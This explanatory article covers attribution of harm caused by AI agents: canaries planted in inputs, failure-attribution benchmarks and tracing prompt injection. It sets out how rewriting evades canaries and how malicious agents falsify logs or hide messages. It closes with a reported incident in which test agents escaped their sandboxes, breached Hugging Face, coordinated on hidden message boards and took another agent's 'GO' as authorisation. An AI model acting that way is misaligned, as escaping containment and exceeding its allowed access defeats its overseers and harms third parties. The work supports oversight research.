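Many callers are angry, so anger alone cannot identify one, and the protocol relies on combinations of properties instead. The researchers used 30 properties for conversations, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. They had a language model propose candidates, then measured how often each occurred in 500 ordinary examples. They rejected rare properties, which an adversary might notice, and very common ones, which would do little to identify the right session. They also chose properties that an agent needs to understand to do its job, so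 that removing them should make the agent less effective.

### Conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. The first used about 200,000 synthetic conversations, each with six messages from a person and six from an agent. A language model rewrote some of the person's messages to plant certain writing habits in them. The second used 10,000 real web pages, which a language model altered to suggest, for instance, a local business or a news site. They measured false positives on about 180,000 conversations and 200,000 pages without planted marks.

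In the third setting, an agent tried to break into 15 deliberately vulnerable websites and recover a hidden string from each. The marks were the same kinds of page properties as in the web tests. The researchers rewrote the pages without changing the links, forms and data the agent needed.

The table shows the results with five planted properties. The general rewording column covers tests in which the operator's software rephrased all incoming text with no information about which properties to look for. The informed rewriting column covers tests in which the software had the full list of possible properties but no information about which five the authority had planted.

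| Setting | Matches required | TPR, no rewriting | TPR, general rewording | TPR, informed rewriting | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

When nothing was rewritten, the vendor found nearly all the marked sessions in every setting, but the false positive rates differed widely. The vendor can reduce false positives by requiring more matches. For web pages, requiring all five matches reduced the false positive rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the true positive rate fell to 86.3%.

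The cyber results are the least certain. The TPR of 96.4% means the classifier detected 27 of 28 marked sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. Chocron and colleagues had only 150 unmarked sessions for measuring the FPR. The marked examples in the web and cyber tests were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find each property in. They did not test examples of equal length, so part of the measured TPR may come from this difference.

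The cyber results also show why combinations of page properties are less distinctive than they might seem. The classifier detected an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session. If every session contained exactly six, at least four of a random set of five would appear in a given session only about 0.3% of the time. The measured false positive rate was ten times as high, probably because some sessions contain many more properties than average and so match far more often.

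### What evasion costs the adversary

Informed rewriting had little effect on web pages, because a page shows its purpose in many places, including headings, menus and body text. It worked much better on conversations, where a property might appear in only one message. After such rewriting, the vendor found fewer than one in five marked conversations.

Chocron and colleagues argue that such rewriting damages the agent's own work. They measured the damage with nine planted properties in each conversation, more than in the table. Informed rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that loses a victim's name or the amount of a payment would probably be less convincing. The vendor still found 84.7% of these conversations.

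In the hacking exercises, the agent solved 46% of the challenges when the pages carried no marks. With six planted properties, it solved 39% without rewriting and 17% with informed rewriting. With seven, those rates fell to 31% and 9%.

These measurements do not show how much performance the adversary lost by reducing detection of conversations to 19.2%, because that result used five properties, a gap Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. In the hacking exercises with five properties, the agent did slightly better with informed rewriting than without it (25.0% against 21.4%), although each figure comes from only 28 sessions. The evidence that evasion hurts performance is therefore stronger for larger numbers of planted properties.

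Planting more properties also makes evasion harder. With nine properties planted, the vendor found 92% of rewritten conversations when it required two matches and 47% when it required four. Requiring fewer matches would also flag more innocent conversations.

An adversary could instead prevent attribution by refusing any input that might carry a mark. But ordinary inputs also contain many of the listed properties, and the adversary doesn't know which combination to look for. At strict vendor thresholds, it would have to discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked cyber sessions. A scammer who can easily contact more people might accept that loss, but an intruder who needs to read a particular website could not.

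### False matches in a vendor's logs

Suppose 100,000 unrelated conversations are active at a vendor during the time window, along with the one the authority wants. At an FPR of 1.5%, the search returns

100,000 × 0.015 = 1,500

false matches. It also has a 96.4% chance of finding the right conversation, so at best one result in about 1,500 is correct. The next table gives the same calculation for other settings and thresholds.

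| Setting | Matches required | TPR | FPR | False matches among 1,000 sessions | False matches among 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 15 | 1,500 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 2 | 200 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 106 | 10,600 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 2 | 230 |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 36 | 3,600 |

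A vendor that suspended every matching account would therefore punish far more innocent operators than guilty ones, so the protocol returns a ranked list for people to review. A reviewer can compare each session with what the authority knows about the incident, such as the subject of a scam or the website under attack. The ranking is of limited help because, with five planted properties and a threshold of three, a matching session can have only three possible scores, and many sessions will tie.

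Chocron and colleagues say the method reduces millions of concurrent sessions to a list that an abuse team can review. But with a million conversations in the window, even the stricter threshold would produce about 2,000 false matches, and requests to several vendors would add more. To keep the list manageable, a search for a semantic canary needs a short window, a strict threshold or other evidence. A random lexical canary produces almost no false matches, so it avoids this problem when the operator is not trying to evade attribution.

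The measured rates may also differ from those in real logs, because the unmarked conversations were synthetic and came from a single small model, and none of them had passed through an adversary's rewriting software. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors restrict and record requests, review matches before acting on them, and choose thresholds according to how much harm a false match would do.

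### Which account the search finds

A match is evidence that an account's model read the mark, but it does not establish that the session caused the harm. If several agents read the same marked page during the window, all of them will match.

The method also does not lead back to earlier links in a delegation chain. Suppose that, in the case of the misdirected payment, the software company's assistant had hired a research agent from another operator. A mark on a web page would lead to the other operator's account but not to the assistant or the bookkeeper, because their request reached the research agent before it read the page. If the research agent copied marked text into its report, the text could reach other agents, and their sessions might then match too. Chocron and colleagues tested only single agents, so they did not measure how often marks survive when one agent passes text to another.

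An investigator may not need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues count any piece of an agent's input as a lexical canary if it is long enough and unique within the search window. The false account number might qualify, since the research agent's model must have read it. If the vendor still had the logs, a search for that number could find the session and the software company's account. The company might then be able to identify its customer, but the search would not show who put the number on the web page.

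Without such a string, the authority has to reach the agent while it is still active. The protocol therefore works better against a continuing scam or intrusion than against an agent that has done its damage and stopped.

The protocol does not cover agents whose models run on the operator's own computers, because no vendor has a log to search. It does cover openly available models if an outside company hosts them. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators tend to use hosted models because they are more capable and easier to set up, but they accept that an adversary can evade the method by avoiding hosted models.

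## Finding the agent, the step or the prompt from complete logs

A canary search can lead investigators to the account behind an agent. Even if they then obtain every record the operator and the vendor hold, including messages between agents, model calls and tool use, they still have to work out which of perhaps a hundred steps went wrong and which words caused it. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models can do this by reading the log. In most of these tests, the agents had failed at an ordinary task and nobody was trying to hide anything.

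### Which error counts

Agents make many mistakes that do no harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of the runs that succeeded. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore look for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If *Z* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, a mistake at step *t* is decisive when

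*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

In the case of the misdirected payment, the log might contain four steps:

1. The assistant asks the research agent for the supplier's bank details.
2. The research agent opens the web page with the planted instruction.
3. The research agent reports the false account number.
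4. The payment agent transfers the money.

The assistant's request was reasonable, and so was opening the page. If the report had been correct, the money would have gone to the supplier, so the report is the decisive error and the research agent is the responsible agent.

Now suppose the payment agent should have compared new account numbers with the firm's records, which held the right number, but skipped the check. Correcting step 4 would also have saved the money, so both errors are decisive. Choosing the earliest still puts responsibility on the research agent.

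In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run can still recover until that agent fails to do so, so under this rule the payment agent is responsible. Two investigators using different rules could therefore agree on every fact in the log and still name different agents. With Du and Chen's grades of causal involvement, they wouldn't have to choose one agent, because each error would get a grade of 1.

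The opposite problem arises when two research agents independently report the false number and either report would have been enough to send the money astray. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the test as correcting one step and letting the rest of the run unfold. If investigators correct one report, the money still goes astray because of the other. Under this test, neither report is decisive and nobody is responsible, whereas Du and Chen would give each report ½. Zhang and colleagues' definition also corrects the later steps, which would make the earlier report decisive. Taken literally, though, that wording could also single out an early slip that made no difference.

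Failures with several causes may be common in some designs. For *Aegis* (2025), a collection of 9,533 runs, researchers planted errors in agents to make systems fail. They targeted an average of 3.6 agents in a complex framework called MacNet and 1.9 in a simpler one where agents debate, though fewer may have been enough. Some newer tests allow for shared causes. *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts any member of a set of responsible agents and steps, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in another benchmark have several acceptable answers.

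### How far experts agree

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. The tasks were questions that required agents to search the web, read files or write code. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for that question, and these runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand, and had up to 130 steps.

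Three experts divided up the logs and, for each log, named the responsible agent and the decisive step and gave a reason. They marked 15% to 30% of these initial labels as uncertain and discussed those cases until they agreed. Finally, they checked one another's work. The process took them about 84 hours, partly because they sometimes had to revisit websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

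Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the three experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They therefore disagreed about the step 36% as often as they would have by chance.

Experts agree much less when they can name as many steps as they like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, two did in 27.8%, and only one did in 56.1%. The disagreements often came from different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first,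 while another considers it just as reasonable to start by writing code.

According to In and colleagues, models only seem bad at attribution because benchmarks allow only one right answer. When the researchers ran each model several times and ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, the rankings were much closer to the experts' combined ranking than random ones were. Such a ranking is useful to a developer, who can check several suspect steps and fix them all, but less useful to someone deciding whom to hold responsible. A step that only one expert in three would blame is weak grounds for an accusation.

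### Three ways to question a model

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to find the decisive error in a log. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the error, then halved that part again until one step remained. The table averages the model's accuracy over the two kinds of system, and over tests where it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

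| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

One method was best at identifying the responsible agent, and another was best at identifying the step. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents' behaviour but tends to lose track of individual steps. A model that stops at the first apparent mistake examines each step more closely but doesn't read what came after.

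In a combination of the two methods, the model first chose an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps. It found the exact step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One runs this way, compared with 7.9% when it read one step at a time. The combined method used almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the log.

Finding the step is harder than finding the agent, partly because there are more steps to choose from. A Magentic-One log averages about 52 steps but involves only five agents. Investigators can also name the right agent even if they misunderstand what it did wrong. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the exact step.

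Early errors are especially hard to find because their effects may not appear until much later. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, a model found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Late errors often leave an obvious trace, such as a failed command, whereas an early error may be a poor plan that looked sensible until several agents had followed it.

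An approximate answer may be good enough if a person is going to read that part of the log. The method of reading the whole log at once got within five steps of the decisive error in 43.1% of Magentic-One runs. The methods were also better at finding patterns across many failures than at explaining a single failure. All three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, which helps a developer but doesn't establish responsibility for a particular failure.

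### What fuller records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues found that the missing inputs made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the dataset's cases. In the payment example, a log of outputs would show the research agent reporting a false number. Without the page's text, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had misread a correct number, invented one or followed a planted instruction.

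They therefore built a benchmark called TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems. A program between the agents and their model recorded every request and response, as well as tool use. Each record also includes the agents' instructions and the system's code. An investigating agent running on GPT-4o could look through these records and open individual steps.

With the complete record, it identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the exact step 30.3% of the time. With outputs alone, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Missing inputs reduced step accuracy more because an agent's role often suggests who was responsible, while judging a particular action requires knowing what information the agent had at the time.

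The investigating agent also knew the correct answer to each task, or whether the finished code had passed its tests. Without this information, its accuracy fell to 59.1% in identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% in identifying the step. Someone investigating a misdirected payment would usually know where the money should have gone, so the higher figures may be more relevant to that kind of case.

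### Following an error through the log

Methods developed in 2026 do better by following information from one agent to another. Liao and colleagues' method, called EMFA, has five stages. In the payment case, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible, which is the transfer to the wrong account.
2. Turn the log into a graph that shows which steps produced information and which steps used it.
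3. Trace the false number back through the graph, marking where an agent introduced it, passed it on, changed it or corrected it. A separate check looks for agents repeating the same unsuccessful action.
4. Choose up to four candidate errors, with at most two from the trail of information and two from the repeated actions.
5. Ask a language model whether correcting each candidate would have prevented the failure, and select the earliest decisive one.

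The payment agent used the false number but did not introduce it, so EMFA would probably select the research agent's report. The last stage relies on a model's judgement, since nobody reruns the system to see what would have happened.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network in *ASCon*. It converts each step into a list of numbers and combines this with information from neighbouring steps. It treats earlier and later steps separately, because earlier ones help show whether an action was wrong and later ones show its effects. The network then summarises each agent's behaviour from its own steps and uses that summary to reassess each step. A step that looks reasonable for a web-browsing agent might look wrong for one whose job is to check calculations.

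*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shortens the log before a model reads it. It works backwards from the final result, keeping steps linked by a handover of work or by distinctive repeated content, such as an unusual number. A false account number would link the transfer to the research agent's report even if many unrelated steps came between them. The model also receives a brief outline of the whole run, which covers what happened outside the selected steps.

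The table compares these methods on all 184 Who&When runs. EMFA's figures combine its separate results for the two kinds of system.

| Method | Model that reads the log | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| ASCon alone | None | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| ASCon's predictions added to the log | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
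| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

Long logs are still hard for a newer model on its own. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each log all at once, it found the exact step in 39.7% of the short runs but only 3.4% (2 of 58) of the Magentic-One runs. CoLFA raised the Magentic-One figure to 32.8% with the same model.

EMFA and CoLFA score almost the same, although CoLFA had the correct answers to the tasks and EMFA did not. EMFA's accuracy may depend on how well its instructions suit a particular model. It found the exact step in 50% of the short runs with GPT-4o, but in about 40% with three other models. EMFA also uses rules about who is responsible in cases such as when one agent writes a bad plan and another carries it out. These rules may help it match the labellers' conventions as well as find causes.

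Accuracy can depend heavily on the test collection, as ASCon's results show. ASCon was trained on the training portion of TracerTraj, and on that collection it found the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the exact step in 63.3%. On Who&When, with no further training, it found the right agent in 45.7% of runs and the exact step in 20.1%. Its predictions were still useful as hints, raising the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the exact step from 22.3% to 43.5%.

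Accuracy is also much lower on longer runs. Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, without giving it the correct answers. At best, it identified the right agent in 52.3% of cases and the exact step in 23.6%. Its answer was off by about 35 steps on average and came within five steps of the decisive error only 36.2% of the time, so an investigator who read only the five steps on either side would usually miss the error.

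### High scores for the wrong reasons

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so researchers also create failures whose cause they already know. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 of these, each made by planting one error in a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. However, a planted error may be recognisable in ways that a natural one is not.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a simple word-counting classifier could find planted errors in agent logs. The classifier read the agent's reasoning one step at a time, without seeing the task or the other steps, so it could not check whether an action contradicted anything earlier. It still picked the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the systems in Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole log, picked it in 58.8% of runs from one of those two systems.

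In that system, missing reasoning also revealed where the error was. Because of how the researchers had planted it, the agent's written reasoning stopped at that point in all but one of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers left the error unchanged and filled the empty fields after it with ordinary reasoning about the task. Models without this training lost at most nine points.

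Which of two methods ranks higher can also depend on whether the errors are planted or natural. On the AFTraj benchmark, which contains both kinds, a word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 were each right 50.3% of the time. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. A different mix of errors would have put one method ahead. Some of the difference between planted and natural errors may come from the kinds of task, because every coding failure in the test was planted and most natural failures came from tool-use tasks.

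The choice of score matters too, especially when several agents share the cause. On Aegis, blaming every agent in every run had an F1 score of 49.2%, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of runs, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone. The exact-match score is much more informative for an investigation that might lead to penalties, because it marks a run as wrong if any innocent agent is blamed.

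### Rerunning the system

A person or a model reading a finished log can only judge what would have happened if something had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such judgments cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the system to a point during the run, changing one thing the agent has seen, and letting the run continue.

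In the payment case, investigators could restore a copy of the system to the moment before the research agent wrote its report, then run it several times with the planted line and several times with harmless text of the same length in its place. If the false number appeared in eight of ten runs with the line and in none of ten without it, that would be strong evidence that the line caused the false number. A single run of each kind would not be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

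Restoring the system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and repeated a fixed sequence of actions with no language model involved. In one experiment, the restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original.

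The final outcome was the same in all these runs, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem. Neither would comparing the copies with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend first rerunning the system unchanged and measuring how often it matches the original. If a vendor hosts the model, exact repetition may be impossible, and investigators would then have to compare how often each result occurs over many runs.

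Few researchers have restored a working system partway through a run and continued with the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that did this, and the other found three.

In one test, Chen and colleagues reran the systems. Their investigating agent identified up to three possible errors, changed the input at each step where one might have occurred to steer the original agent away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the exact step, and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the agent. Three steps can show whether an agent's behaviour improves, but not whether the task would have succeeded. The researchers stopped after three steps because longer runs vary more for unrelated reasons, and because many failures stemmed from the system's design,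 so correcting one step might not have made the task succeed.

Rerunning a real incident raises further problems because the web page may have changed, the operator may have updated the agent, and the money has already left the account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting an agent's history while leaving the damage in place, because the agent would then face a situation that could never have arisen. So investigators would also have to restore the firm's accounts in the copy.

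### From an output back to a passage

After finding the research agent's report, investigators still need to work out which words in the agent's input produced it. The agent may have read dozens of pages, along with its operator's instructions and the assistant's request. *TracLLM* (2025) presents a way to search a long input for the passages that contributed most to a given output.

One way to measure a passage's contribution is to remove it and see how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same output:

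contribution = log *P*(output | full input) − log *P*(output | input without the passage)

Doing this for every passage takes a long time, so TracLLM tests groups of passages first. Suppose the input has 320 passages and the investigator wants the five most important. The search would go as follows:

1. Divide the input into ten groups of 32 passages.
2. Measure the contribution of each group and keep the best five.
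3. Split each remaining group in half, giving ten groups of 16.
4. Repeat until each group contains a single passage, then keep the best five.

This takes six rounds of ten measurements, or 60 in all, instead of 320. The reduction is larger for longer inputs. The method can miss the responsible passage if the group containing it scores poorly in an early round and drops out.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss causes when several passages have the same effect. Suppose two pages contain the false account number, and the model reports that number 90% of the time if it sees either page or both, but never if it sees neither. Removing one page makes no difference, so each seems to contribute nothing. TracLLM can instead calculate Shapley values by adding the passages in different orders and averaging how much each one raises the probability of the output. Whichever page comes first adds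 90 percentage points and the other adds none, so each averages 45. TracLLM combines several such measures because each can miss causes that another detects.

In experiments that included prompt injection and false documents planted in a searchable collection, *TracLLM* was effective at finding the passages responsible. But *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM needs hundreds of seconds to trace one answer, and proposes using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the input as it writes. This is faster but requires access to the model's internals.

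*PromptLocate* (2025) deals specifically with planted instructions. It splits the input into segments that each make sense on their own, finds the ones that contain a planted instruction, and then looks for any data the attacker supplied with it. In the payment case, the instruction might be to report a different account, and the data would be the account number. In tests on 16 kinds of attack, eight of them new, it located the planted text accurately.

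These methods trace the output of one model call. To get from the transfer back to the web page, an investigator would have to trace the payment agent's action to the research agent's report, and then the report to the page. If each trace were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time, and five such traces would all be right only 59% of the time. Even if every trace were right, they would identify only the page, not the stranger.

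The apparent source of a passage can affect a model as much as its wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers presented identical false claims to models as the model's own earlier reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or its memory. Depending on the apparent source, the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A log that records a passage without its apparent source may therefore omit part of the cause of a model's behavior.

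Counting which sources deliver the most harmful instructions can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied recorded attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived in responses from online services rather than in local files. But the benchmark was built with 84.6% of its test tasks in that category. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed for, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either route is more dangerous.

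### Deliberate harm and false records

The failure-attribution accuracy figures above all come from agents that were trying to do their task and logs that recorded what they actually did. An agent under an attacker's control may falsify its results or shift the blame to another agent. Laws and colleagues tested such attacks in hop-by-hop systems and found that a single malicious agent could make every task fail.

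Some of the attacks are designed to mislead an investigator. A malicious agent can get an honest one to give the wrong answer, or it can pass on an altered list of completed work so that later agents reason from false information. In a log made up of the agents' own messages, the honest agent may then appear to have made the decisive error, even though the test for such an error works as intended, because the log gives a false account of events.

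Judging intent also takes other evidence, because correcting a step may prevent the harm whether the agent misunderstood its task, obeyed a planted instruction or acted on its operator's orders. Agents may also coordinate through steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that agents that are safe individually can become unsafe in combination, so an investigator who examines each agent's steps separately may find no error.

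Laws and colleagues combined tamper-evident records with an auditor that checks them for broken rules and uses a language model to look for harmful actions that break no rules. The system detected 98% of the attacks and attributed them to the right agent. The researchers assumed that honest agents followed the recording rules and that malicious agents did not work together. The 98% figure covers only attacks, so it does not measure how often the auditor would blame an innocent agent when nothing was wrong.

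The methods depend on trustworthy logs to different degrees. EMFA, ASCon and CoLFA use only the log, so a convincing false entry could mislead all of them. Xu and Gao's results suggest that even truthful but irrelevant text can mislead a model trained on superficial clues, and an agent controls much of the text in its own log. Rerunning the system is a partial check, because a rerun based on a false entry may not reproduce what happened, but investigators still need an accurate starting point for the rerun.

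TracLLM and similar methods need the exact text that the model received. If an operator deleted the planted instruction from the research agent's log, the search would instead identify whichever remaining passage contributed most. The vendor's copy of the model call could help, because the operator cannot edit it. Chen and colleagues' recording program could also help if someone other than the suspect runs it, because it captures what passes between an agent and its model without relying on the agent to report it. Neither record would prove that a tool did what it reported, so an investigator would still have to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

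## How investigators traced agents in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intruder's actions but could not tell who was behind them. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked another company, although it had records of their work. The companies connected their investigations a week after the intrusion ended, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them.

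### Two investigations of one intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. They ran in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and were not supposed to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply agents with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face with credentials they had found exposed online.

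| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity connected with Artifactory |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and link the two investigations |
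| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company could learn on its own about an attack on its systems. By using language models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, it reconstructed the timeline within hours, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. It concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack. But it could not tell whether the agents ran on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an openly available one. The distinction mattered for tracing because only a hosted model has a vendor with logs to search.

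OpenAI's investigators started from the alert of 19 July, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. They used a file that agents had left on a public storage platform to identify an account where the agents were keeping stolen credentials and other material. Some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company.

Hugging Face replied that it had cancelled two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These three matches established the link. The companies already held these records, but neither could see the matches until they spoke to each other.

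A credential is a long string that is very unlikely to match by chance, so it can work like a lexical canary that nobody had to plant. But OpenAI says the matching credentials made it only "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. One reason for caution is that the agents had collected many credentials from public sources, where another intruder could have found them too. The server name was more specific because it belonged to OpenAI. The storage account was also strong evidence because both investigations had reached it independently.

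Neither company describes comparing the timing of network traffic. Doing so would probably have been difficult, because the agents controlled the compromised machines without a continuous connection. The agents left commands in a public dataset, which the machines checked at intervals, and sent some requests through an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. This arrangement resembles the DNS tunnels that ESPRESSO almost never matched at its strictest setting.

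Network addresses were an ambiguous clue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions that Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests on 10 July as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from one of its servers would not alone have suggested an attack.

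### Warnings that came earlier

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production server early on 11 July, and it took nine days to identify whose agents they were. OpenAI had received several warnings before then.

In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders correctly linked the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. The responders rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.

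Part of the delay therefore came from a failure to act on a correct attribution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and knew what to look for.

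### Reuse without delegation

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task, but it gave many of them the same Artifactory credential, so they could read and write in the same place. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the collection became a message board. The rebuild in early July erased the board and removed the shared credential, but by 8 July agents had created a new board that required no login.

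Both arrangements made the service's own records less useful for tracing. Many agents using the same credential would appear as a single user in a log that identifies users by credential, and the log would not show which user made a request without a login.

The board also let agents build on one another's findings without anyone handing over a task. On 10 July, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The next day it discovered how to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its version, and hundreds more joined in. That afternoon, agent JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

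Some agents did not need the board. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. They could do this without exchanging messages with those earlier agents.

In the misdirected payment case, an investigator can follow each message from the agent that received it to the agent that sent it. An agent that posts a note on a shared board doesn't know who will read it, so tracing an action through the board requires records of who read each note as well as who wrote it. A reader may also combine notes from several agents, so the trace can form a network with many starting points.

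This makes it hard to say which agent was responsible, even when the facts are known. 38148c is an obvious candidate because it found both the credentials and the first way in. But the credentials were already public and other agents were looking for credentials, so one of them might have found these soon afterwards. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, was not essential either, because other agents had set up a separate board about five hours earlier and PHASEONE10841 had no information about it.

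Correcting one agent's action might not have prevented the harm, as with the two research agents that reported the same false number. In that case, investigators using a test for a single decisive error could find no agent responsible, even though about 700 took part by METR's count.

### Orders from other agents

Agents also assigned work to one another. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments and accounted for about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

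An investigator could reconstruct something like a delegation chain for these agents, but nobody with authority over the work had started it. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The messages show who gave the order, but an investigator would need a record of delegated authority to establish whether anyone had the right to give it.

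The original prompts do not explain the attack by themselves. They told each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program, and warned that other approaches would fail the test. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

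(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

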